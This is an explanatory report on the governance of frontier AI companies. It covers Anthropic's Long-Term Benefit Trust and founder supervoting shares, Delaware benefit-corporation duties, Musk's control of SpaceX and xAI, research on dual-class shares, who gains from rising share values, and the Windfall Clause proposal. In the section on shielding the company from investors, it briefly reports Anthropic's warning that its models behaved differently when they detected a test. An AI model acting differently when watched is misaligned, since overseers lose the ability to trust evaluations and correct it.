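Frazier calls the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He adds that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. The effect may last, because each group of trustees chooses the next. Morley and colleagues compare this to how hospital boards appoint their own members. But a hospital board can usually see whether patients are getting care, while trustees watching for a rare catastrophe may go years without learning whether they chose good directors.

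A trustee can have a financial interest in Anthropic without owning shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He gave up his vote when he took the job, and nothing suggests that he had favoured the company beforehand. But a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason not to upset its managers. Barring trustees from working there for several years after they leave would remove most of that temptation, but it would also put off some good candidates.

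### From a committee to a founder majority

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it with outside lawyers in the meantime. Anthropic announced the new design in 2023, calling it an experiment that the company was not ready to recommend to others.

The new trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Investors who had joined in 2023 or later would elect another director. This gradual approach gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes while it was small. It also meant that investors put in billions of dollars before the trust had a majority, and they could see the trustees' appointments before deciding whether to invest more.

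By February 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust had the right to elect four. Its choices included Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its shareholders to approve a version similar to the one at Palantir, a data company, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic issued the Class F share just before the public offering.

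Outside investors lost the most from this change. They could previously choose one director, but the founders now control the general vote that elects three directors. The trust kept its four seats, though one of them requires the committee's consent. Existing shareholders were asked to approve the plan, so many presumably thought that founder control was worth the loss of votes, or that Anthropic's shares would sell well anyway.

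### Who can change or end the trust

In the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust with the shareholders' agreement or, until the trust had the right to elect most of the board, with the directors' agreement. A "failsafe" also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would increase as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues wrote that the failsafe protected shareholders from the trustees.

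*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier forum post, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the shareholder majority needed to overrule the trustees. If the threshold were 60% and a few large investors held that much, the trustees would have to avoid offending them. If it were 95%, shareholders could hardly ever overrule the trustees.

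The terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal report describing the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed its agreements with the trust and the founders alongside the S-1, so investors in the public offering could read them before buying. This answers much of the complaint about secrecy, although Anthropic had withheld the terms for three years while asking the public to trust the safeguard.

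Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the failsafe now works in the founders' favor if the employees vote with them. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. If the founders and trustees disagreed about the seventh director or anything else, the employees could therefore decide the outcome.

OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, but they still reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. A formal vote is more orderly, and it gives the founders a reason to persuade employees before overriding the trust. But Anthropic's employees have conflicting motives. Someone with $5 million of its stock would lose $500,000 if a safety decision cut the share price by 10%. Many employees also joined because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to help founders who had abandoned the mission. Nobody will know which motive is stronger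 until such a vote takes place.

### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of shareholders and affected people against the company's public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of ordinary companies must instead act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", according to the July 2026 Delaware ruling *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which Gadinis (2026) quotes in *Berkeley Law professor*.

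Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. In 2022 Elon Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had believed that he would run the company in a way that harmed the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that harm against the price. At Anthropic, a hostile buyer would also have to win over the founders, because even buying every Class A share would give the buyer only 49.9% of the general vote.

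Directors have a duty to balance these interests, but they decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a release would add $10 billion to Anthropic's value but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to others. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a director who weighs every dollar equally would approve the release, while one who gives extra weight to catastrophes might refuse. Under Delaware's statute, either decision is lawful if the director is informed and has no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

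Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, while 2% of the company would cost about $28 billion. The public offering therefore made it much easier to sue. Two thousand people with $1,000 of stock each could bring a case together, although they would probably struggle to prove that the directors' decision was indefensible.

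A customer or a worker who loses a job to AI can't sue on this ground without enough shares, because the directors owe no enforceable duty to people just because the public benefit concerns them. The trust probably can't sue either, since its one share is a tiny fraction of the total and has no economic value, but it can replace directors.

Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic itself can hold the trustees to their duty, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Members of the public cannot, so the trust depends on insiders and investors to enforce terms meant to protect people outside the company. Anthropic has also made no agreement like the one that lets California's attorney general hold OpenAI to specific safety conditions.

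### The case for shielding the company from investors

Anthropic bases its argument for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits that a company's activity creates for people who never agreed to them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic over price, but someone harmed by a cyberattack that used its model had no say in the sale. Directors are under pressure to pursue profit because shareholders elect them, can sue them and often pay them in stock. Anthropic expects this pressure to do little harm in most decisions, because its safety research depends on commercial success. It wants the trust to matter in extreme cases, such as a race to release a model before testing it for catastrophic risks.

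Founder control adds protection in those cases if the founders share the trustees' concerns. In their letter to investors, the founders describe withholding their most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They did this before they had the Class F share, so they didn't need a voting majority. But Anthropic was then a private company whose investors had chosen to back its mission. A public company's shareholders may have bought in the day before and want to sell within weeks.

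Anthropic defends its choice of founders by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If it is wrong about these seven people, the structure has few remedies. Class A holders can sell their shares, but Anthropic warns in the prospectus that their votes will generally not change the outcome.

The legal scholar Jesse Fried makes a similar complaint about guardians in general. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it wanted, however much it hurt the ice cream maker's owner, Unilever, and that its members were hard to remove. Unilever lost at least $20 billion of market value in the months after a July 2021 dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory. The dispute probably explains only part of the fall, because Unilever also warned that month about rising costs.

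Fried's objection conflicts with the objection that the trust is powerless. If shareholders could easily remove trustees, the trustees would be accountable but could not resist pressure for profit. Anthropic's compromise lets the founders and staff overrule the trustees, but ordinary investors cannot do so on their own. This protects well against impatient shareholders but poorly against founders who become overconfident or decide that beating a rival matters more than caution.

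Gadinis thinks protection from markets is useful but insufficient. In scandals such as Enron and FTX, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use. A director whom investors cannot dismiss can still do little about a failure that nobody reports. Gadinis expects a stock market listing to help, because listed companies must disclose more and face constant questions from investors.

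Anthropic's voting structure also doesn't protect it from competitors, because customers can put pressure on the company by leaving for a rival. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead American companies to loosen their own safeguards.

Investors also keep some influence through the share price. Anthropic may have to sell more shares to pay for the computing power it has ordered. At $83 a share, it could raise $50 billion by issuing about 600 million shares, or 3.5% of the present total. If the price halved, it would have to issue twice as many to raise the same amount, and grant employees twice as many to give them the same pay. Founders who ignored a falling share price would keep their majority, but they might be unable to afford the computing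 power and staff needed to stay at the frontier.

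## Who gains when founders and ordinary shareholders keep the profits?

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, have no cap on returns, no controlling charity and no trust. Their shareholders keep whatever remains after costs and taxes. Most of the world's large companies work this way, and there are good arguments for it.

### The case for ordinary shares

Companies can raise large sums by selling ordinary shares. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its first sale of shares to the public, in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). OpenAI wanted to attract investment on this scale, so it replaced its capped claims with ordinary shares, which are easier to value.

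Uncapped shares also let a few successes pay for many failures. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 20 AI start-ups, and 19 of them fail. The last one has to return $20 million for the investor to break even. If returns were capped at ten times the investment, the investor would lose at least half the money, however well the last company did.

Shareholders can judge directors fairly easily because they mostly want one thing, a higher return. The legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel wrote in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager told to serve both shareholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither". A director of a public benefit corporation who loses money can always reply that the public gained. But their argument assumes that shareholders can do something about a bad director, and that a higher return for shareholders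 doesn't seriously harm anyone else.

Most of the benefit of a new technology usually goes to people who own no part of it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed nearly all the rest to customers through lower prices. At that rate, an AI industry that earned $1 trillion from its innovations would create about $45 trillion of value in total. Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, so a company with no close rival could keep much more. It also doesn't show how everyone else shares the remaining gains.

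### Musk's stake in SpaceX

SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. It has also developed the chatbot Grok since buying xAI in February 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* that the company made a third-quarter profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion. SpaceX plans to pay no dividends, so its owners gain only if the share price rises.

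The public owns Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each, and Musk owns nearly all of them. His holdings in the table come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the listing, and the October share count comes from SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The table excludes shares he has an option to buy. We assume he has sold nothing since, because he agreed not to sell for 366 days.

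| | Expected at listing, June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 13.08 billion | 13.58 billion |
| Musk's shares | 6.07 billion | 6.07 billion |
| Musk's economic stake | 46% | 45% |
| Musk's share of the votes | 82% | 86% |

Musk's economic stake shrank because SpaceX issued new shares. His share of the votes grew because Class B shares normally become Class A shares when their owners sell them, so he can gain voting power without buying any shares. There were about 360 million fewer Class B shares in October than projected in the prospectus, presumably because other holders had sold or converted theirs.

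Musk has not yet earned 1.3 billion of his SpaceX shares. A billion of them depend on the company both reaching a series of market values and establishing a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on vast data centres away from Earth. But Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about 21% of the company's votes. Without them, he would own about 39% of SpaceX.

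The Standard reported in August that Musk had a 48.4% stake worth more than $900 billion. About a quarter of that stake consists of the unearned shares and 350 million shares he has an option to buy.

Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of eight, they elect five. Holders other than Musk have only about 115 million Class B shares, so he could keep only about 0.9% of the company and still choose most of its board. A founder whose shares carried ten votes each, but no separate right to elect directors, would need about 9.1%. Musk would lose his majority in the general vote long before his stake fell to 0.9%, but only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director.

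### Voting, suing or selling

Shareholders who can't vote a manager out may still be able to sue, but SpaceX makes that difficult. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter three days before the listing. Its *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) describes bylaws that send shareholders' disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and forbid class actions. Shareholders must own 3% of SpaceX to sue on its behalf, which is about $55 billion of stock at the offering price of $135 a share. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose.

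Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must also own 3% and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds less than 20% of the votes combined, so nobody can meet the second condition without asking Musk for his support.

Unhappy shareholders can still sell, and if enough of them do, the share price falls and Musk loses more than anyone. His large stake therefore protects outsiders when his interests match theirs, but less so when he or another insider is on the other side of a deal. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three quarters of the money from its offering, partly to repay debt held by xAI's investors and by Valor Equity Partners. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, has a senior position at Valor. Repaying a genuine debt does not in itself favour insiders, but outside shareholders have to trust the board to check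 the terms.

At Tesla, the car maker that Musk also runs, outside shareholders have more power. SpaceX and Tesla discussed a merger in the autumn of 2026, and both boards left Musk off the committees that negotiated it. The deal also needed the support of a majority of all Tesla shares, of which Musk controls about a fifth, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If his economic stake in Tesla is also a fifth, then for every $100 billion by which SpaceX underpaid, he would have gained $45 billion through SpaceX and lost $20 billion through Tesla, a net gain of about $25 billion. The talks ended on 7 December because the committees could not agree on what each company was worth.

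### How xAI lost its public purpose

xAI began with a legal commitment that SpaceX does not have. Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), gives 9 March 2023 as the date of its formation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and that its purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish the results.

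xAI never delivered the annual reports and gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own public purpose. A year later, his lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation.

A month after the change, xAI began powering its Memphis data centre with dozens of gas turbines that lacked the pollution controls it had promised. The old status might not have prevented this, because it would have required directors to consider the people who breathe the fumes but would not have let those people enforce the duty. The episode better illustrates how easily a company can drop a public purpose when its controlling owner no longer wants it.

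### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

The founders of Alphabet (owner of Google) and Meta (owner of Facebook) control their companies with much smaller stakes than Musk's. Nobody controls Microsoft. The figures for these three companies are approximate and come from their 2025 shareholder filings. The last column shows the most total value that the controller would give up for each extra dollar of private benefit, calculated using Bebchuk's inequality.

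| Company | Largest holder or group | Economic stake | Share of votes | Value sacrificed for $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 45% | 86% | $1.22 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 11% | 52% | $8.10 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 61% | $6.40 |
| Microsoft | Vanguard's funds | 9% | 9% | No controller |

By this measure, Alphabet's shareholders have more to fear from their founders than SpaceX's shareholders do from Musk, even though Musk has a far larger share of the votes. But the measure assumes that all controllers have equal opportunities for private benefit, and Musk probably has more because he runs several companies that do business with one another.

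Alphabet also has a third class of shares, created by Google in 2014, that carries no votes. The company can use these shares to pay staff or buy other companies without reducing the founders' voting power. Page and Brin left their management jobs in 2019 but still control the company if they vote together.

At Meta's 2019 meeting, about two thirds of the votes from outside shareholders supported replacing Zuckerberg with an independent chair. The proposal failed because he voted against it. Between 2020 and 2024, Meta's virtual reality division lost about $64 billion. Zuckerberg's own share of that loss was less than $9 billion. He kept investing even after Meta's share price fell by nearly two thirds in 2022. A board that answered to outside shareholders might have saved much of that money. It might also have blocked Meta's later spending on AI, and nobody yet knows whether that would have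 been a mistake.

Microsoft's shareholders have one vote per share and elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive. But many of those shares belong to index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index. The fund's savers receive the gains while its manager usually casts the votes, so profits and control are separate here too. The manager earns only a small fee on the savings and has little reason to study each company closely.

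### Do founders' extra votes help or hurt?

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick tried to separate the effects of insiders' votes from those of their claim on profits, using a comprehensive list of American companies with two share classes from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes.

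This fits the worry about controllers with small stakes, but founders of weaker companies might also be more likely to want extra votes. To account for this, the economists used traits, such as being named after a person, that make a company more likely to have two share classes but should not directly affect its value. The estimated effects were similar in size but statistically weaker.

The effect also seems to change with time. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared companies that went public between 1980 and 2015. Investors at first valued those with two share classes more highly than similar companies with one, but on average this premium disappeared six to nine years after listing. A founder's plans may be most valuable when the company is young, and founders who sell shares over time lose less money from their own mistakes.

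In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. They argue that founders won't give up control voluntarily even when it has become wasteful. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion more with one vote per share, and its founder owns 10%. The founder would gain only $1 billion from the change, so one who values control at $2 billion will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9 billion.

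Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 companies that had gone public over a fifteen-year period with two classes of shares, one of which carried extra votes. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose extra votes never expired traded at a substantial discount to those whose extra votes had an expiry date. Founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways, so the date may not explain the whole gap.

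Some evidence favours letting founders keep control. Dimitrov and Jain (2006) studied 178 American companies that switched from one share class to two between 1979 and 1998. Over the four years after the switch, the companies' shares beat expected returns by about 23%. Founders who are safe from removal may be more willing to issue shares and expand. An expiry date on their control could weaken this benefit, because a founder who expects to lose control in year seven has less reason to start a ten-year project.

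The Council of Institutional Investors wrote to SpaceX asking for one vote per share or, failing that, a seven-year limit on extra votes. It accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value. A limit starting at the listing would have ended Musk's extra votes in 2033, but SpaceX listed without one. The research gives some support for such a limit, although SpaceX was 24 years old when it listed, much older than a typical new public company. All these studies measure only the gain or loss to shareholders, not whether a founder's control makes a company safer.

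### Who owns the shares?

Many people own a small part of these companies. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, counting retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances*. *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 index on 7 July, less than four weeks after it listed, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. New companies must wait at least a year to join the S&P 500.

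Most of those families own very little stock. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* for mid-2025 show that the richest 1% of American households held about 50% of the stocks and mutual funds that households own. The next 9% held about 37%, the next 40% about 12%, and the bottom half about 1%. Foreign investors held roughly 18% of all American stock.

The table divides a $1 trillion rise in market value according to these shares. The Fed's household figures leave out workplace pensions, which spread stock ownership more widely. The second column of figures accounts for them, on the assumption that they hold a quarter of the American-owned shares and that 5% of their gains go to the richest 1%, 45% to each of the two middle groups and 5% to the bottom half. The last column gives Musk 45% of the gain and divides the rest in the same way.

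| Who gains from a $1 trillion rise | Widely held company, no pensions | Widely held company, with pensions | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | – | – | $450 billion |
| Richest 1% (excluding Musk for SpaceX) | $410 billion | $318 billion | $175 billion |
| Next 9% | $303 billion | $320 billion | $176 billion |
| Next 40% | $98 billion | $166 billion | $91 billion |
| Bottom half | $8 billion | $16 billion | $9 billion |
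| Foreign holders | $180 billion | $180 billion | $99 billion |

With pensions included, a $1 trillion rise in the value of a widely held company is worth about $240,000 to the average household in the richest 1% and about $250 to the average household in the bottom half. A 1% pay cut would cost someone who earns $40,000 a year more than that $250, at $400 a year. If SpaceX's value rose by the same $1 trillion, Musk would gain about 50 times as much as the entire bottom half of households combined. The real gap is probably larger, since SpaceX's staff and early investors own much of the rest of the company.

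Pensions also spread gains less than they seem to. Many public pension funds promise a fixed income, so when the shares they own rise, retired teachers don't automatically get more money. The gain mostly reduces what the employer, and therefore the taxpayer, must contribute later.

Estimates of the foreign share depend on whether they count subsidiaries of foreign firms. Rosenthal and Burke of the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, included them in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) and estimated that foreigners owned about 40% of the stock in American companies. Even on a lower estimate, foreign holders receive far more of the gain than the bottom half of American households. Most of the foreign money comes from wealthy countries, so people in poor countries gain mainly as customers, if at all.

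Ordinary savers also tend to buy shares late. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. When the public could first buy its shares, 20 months later, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, and new money accounted for only about a sixth of the increase. Founders, staff, venture funds and large technology companies received most of the rest. Some of this reached savers indirectly, because pension funds invest in venture funds and index funds own Amazon and Google. Google also owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). But Anthropic would have to be worth about $14 trillion, even if it issued no more shares, for people who bought at its public offering to make ten times their money.

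## Can companies bind themselves in advance to share a windfall?

An AI company could promise in advance to share some of its profits with people who own no shares in it, if those profits ever become enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the forum entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signed it would have to donate a rising share of its profits once they passed certain fractions of world economic output.

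OpenAI helped to fund the research, and the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, was working there when it came out.

### What a company would owe

The brackets work like those of an income tax, but are based on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a percentage of world output. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer them only as an illustration.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
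|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company that earned 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the last $1,200 billion. That comes to about $251 billion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit | Donation | Donation as a share of profit |
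|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $240 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 12% | $14.4 trillion | $3.37 trillion | 23% |

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned more than 0.1% of world output, the level above which a company would owe anything. Apple's profit was about 0.06%. Some technology companies have since passed the threshold. After tax, Nvidia was earning about $128 billion a year by late 2025, and Alphabet earned about $132 billion that year. They would owe very little, since a company with $150 billion of profit before tax would donate $300 million.

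No company's profit is close to 1% of gross world product, the level that O'Keefe and colleagues treat as a windfall. Anthropic would need a profit of $1.2 trillion to reach it, about 18 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

### Why sign before the money arrives?

A promise to share profits that will probably never exist costs a company little. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They estimate that the promise would have cost the company $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their estimate reduces the value of future payments by a tenth for each year of delay. The standard method of discounting at 10%, which divides by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, still a small sum for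 a large technology company.

The promise would cost today's leading companies far more. Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of earning 2% of today's world output every year from 2036. Signing would then cost it about $106 billion in today's money, or nearly 8% of its market value at the November offering price.

A company that promised to share a windfall might win goodwill from customers, staff and governments as soon as it signed. Skilled AI researchers can choose where they work, and many care about what their employer does. One study that O'Keefe and his co-authors cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A company that had already made the promise might also face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation.

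The mining company Union Minière tried to share a windfall after receiving it. It had made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The companies most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign a commitment to share it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and suggest that signing should count as evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. They therefore wanted companies to sign before any company had a clear lead.

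### Would US corporate law allow it?

Shareholders might sue directors for promising to give away the company's money. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the directors would win in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely overrule a decision that directors make in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. Directors can defend a donation by saying that the goodwill it creates will help the company.

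The courts also expect donations to be reasonable, and they use the federal tax deduction for corporate gifts, which is capped at 10% of taxable income, as a guide. They apply it loosely. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included gifts to an art museum named after one of the company's directors. The two sides valued the gifts at between 7% and 17% of the company's income.

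A company that earned 12% of world output would donate more than twice what that guide suggests. But O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that a court should consider the promise's expected cost when the company signed it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from the options, but that does not show that they were excessive pay in 2005. Shareholders would also normally have to sue within three years of the signing.

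This defence is weaker for a company that signs now, at an expected cost of $106 billion, than for one that signed in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic have another defence, because they are public benefit corporations.

### Keeping profits out of the brackets

A signatory could try to avoid the clause by assigning its profits to a subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and his co-authors would require the parent company to sign and would count the profits of the whole group. Paying out the profits as dividends first would not work either, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays a dividend. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a later legal analysis, also concludes that dividends would not get around the clause under English law.

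Adding up a group's profits still leaves out most of what a partly owned company earns. For example, if Microsoft had signed the clause and OpenAI had not, it would not have covered the roughly three quarters of OpenAI's profits that belong to other shareholders.

A signatory might also sell its technology to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing from a sale at a fair price. That is true only once the windfall is certain. Suppose a company owns a system with a 10% chance of earning $10 trillion in a single year and a 90% chance of earning nothing. If the company keeps the system, its expected donation is about $177 billion. If it sells the system for its expected value of $1 trillion, its profit stays below 1% of world output and it donates $8.8 billion. To close this gap, the contract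 would have to forbid such sales or require the buyer to sign.

A company can also become very valuable while reporting little profit if it spends what it earns. If it had $2.4 trillion left after its running costs and spent $2.3 trillion of that on research, it would report a profit of $100 billion and owe nothing. Soon after publishing the proposal, O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020) that he increasingly preferred brackets based on a company's market value. Companies have less reason to push down their share price than their reported profit.

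But market value can rise long before a company has cash to give away. When Anthropic went public, its shares were worth about 1.2% of world output, although it had just made an operating loss. Brackets based on market value would therefore work better if companies donated shares rather than cash. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving a charity bonds that turn into shares once the company's profits or market value pass a threshold. The charity would then gain from growth whether or not the company reported a profit.

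Taxes create a different problem. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the forum writer Larks (2023) points out that the brackets use profit before tax, so a company could owe more in tax and donations than it earns. If a government taxed profits at 60% and allowed no deduction for the donation, a company in the top bracket would owe $1.10 on every extra dollar of profit. Larks suggests basing the donation on profit after tax instead. O'Keefe and his co-authors would let a suitable tax replace some of the donation, but someone would have to decide which taxes qualify.

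### If a company refuses to pay

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any contract could bind a company after a windfall. In a 2020 critique, posted online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with $11 trillion of annual profit that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its promise. Under the illustrative brackets, the company would owe about $2 trillion, which would still give it a strong incentive to fight. If the drafters had spent $10 million on the contract, the company could spend many thousands of times as much to get out of it.

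For comparison, Leike describes a libel case that McDonald's brought against two campaigners in 1990. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years, and McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. He doubts that courts have ever handled a spending gap much wider than a thousand to one.

A reader replied that spending more on lawyers brings diminishing returns, because a case eventually depends on the judge and the evidence. The people owed the money could also hire good lawyers, and a fund with a strong claim to $251 billion should have little trouble finding someone to finance its case.

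The law may be a bigger problem. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a company might do better by breaking the contract than keeping it. Courts usually award no more than the other side lost. Suppose a company owes $251 billion and has a 70% chance of having to pay in full if it refuses. Refusing costs it $176 billion on average, plus legal fees and the damage to its reputation.

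Courts also ignore losses they consider too speculative. This matters most when a company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by secretly selling its technology. The fund would then have to convince a judge that the technology might soon earn more than 1% of world output. Once the company has reported such a profit, calculating what it owes is simple.

A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise instead of paying damages. English courts generally refuse to do this if the promise was purely a gift, if damages would be enough, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party. The law student therefore recommends that the fund give the company something in return for its promise, and that the company promise a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the delivery of something nobody can buy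 elsewhere. The parties could also name a panel of experts in advance to estimate the fund's losses, although the company would want some AI sceptics on it.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the contract could make the company pay the fund's legal fees, or give the fund access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that none of this would reliably stop a company with enough money and technology to corrupt or intimidate officials.

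The company and the fund could also agree to weaken the contract. OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to give up its claim above the cap, and nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. A fund should therefore have directors whom the company does not choose. O'Keefe and his co-authors would also give an outside party the right to sue the fund's managers if they neglect its purpose, an idea they take from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne.

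### Who would hand out the money?

O'Keefe and his co-authors describe three ways to distribute a windfall. A panel of experts could give grants to the projects that most improve people's lives. Another body could fund AI projects that serve the United Nations' development goals. Or a trust could treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. Each of about 8.2 billion people would then receive about $31 a year from the company's donation if the company earned 2% of world output, and about $410 if it earned 12%.

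An equal payment is easy to understand and hard to corrupt, but $31 would do little for someone in a rich country. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash. Anna Yelizarova has developed the trust idea further, and the Foresight Institute's recording *Windfall Trust* describes a plan to pay the poorest people first and gradually raise a worldwide minimum income.

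Larks worries that a company's managers would control the money in practice. A founder with 10% of the shares would normally receive 10% of the profits, but might gain control over half of them through a charitable fund. The founder could spend that money on political causes, though not on personal purchases such as a yacht. Larks thinks this would make chief executives more eager to win, especially if they disliked their rivals' politics.

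When readers pointed out that all the proposed distributors were independent of the company, Larks replied that no company seemed to have set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of say over the design of any such trust. Larks would prefer all the companies to agree on the same recipients in advance, so that the managers of every company would know where the money was going, whichever company won.

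### Would a clause make companies race less?

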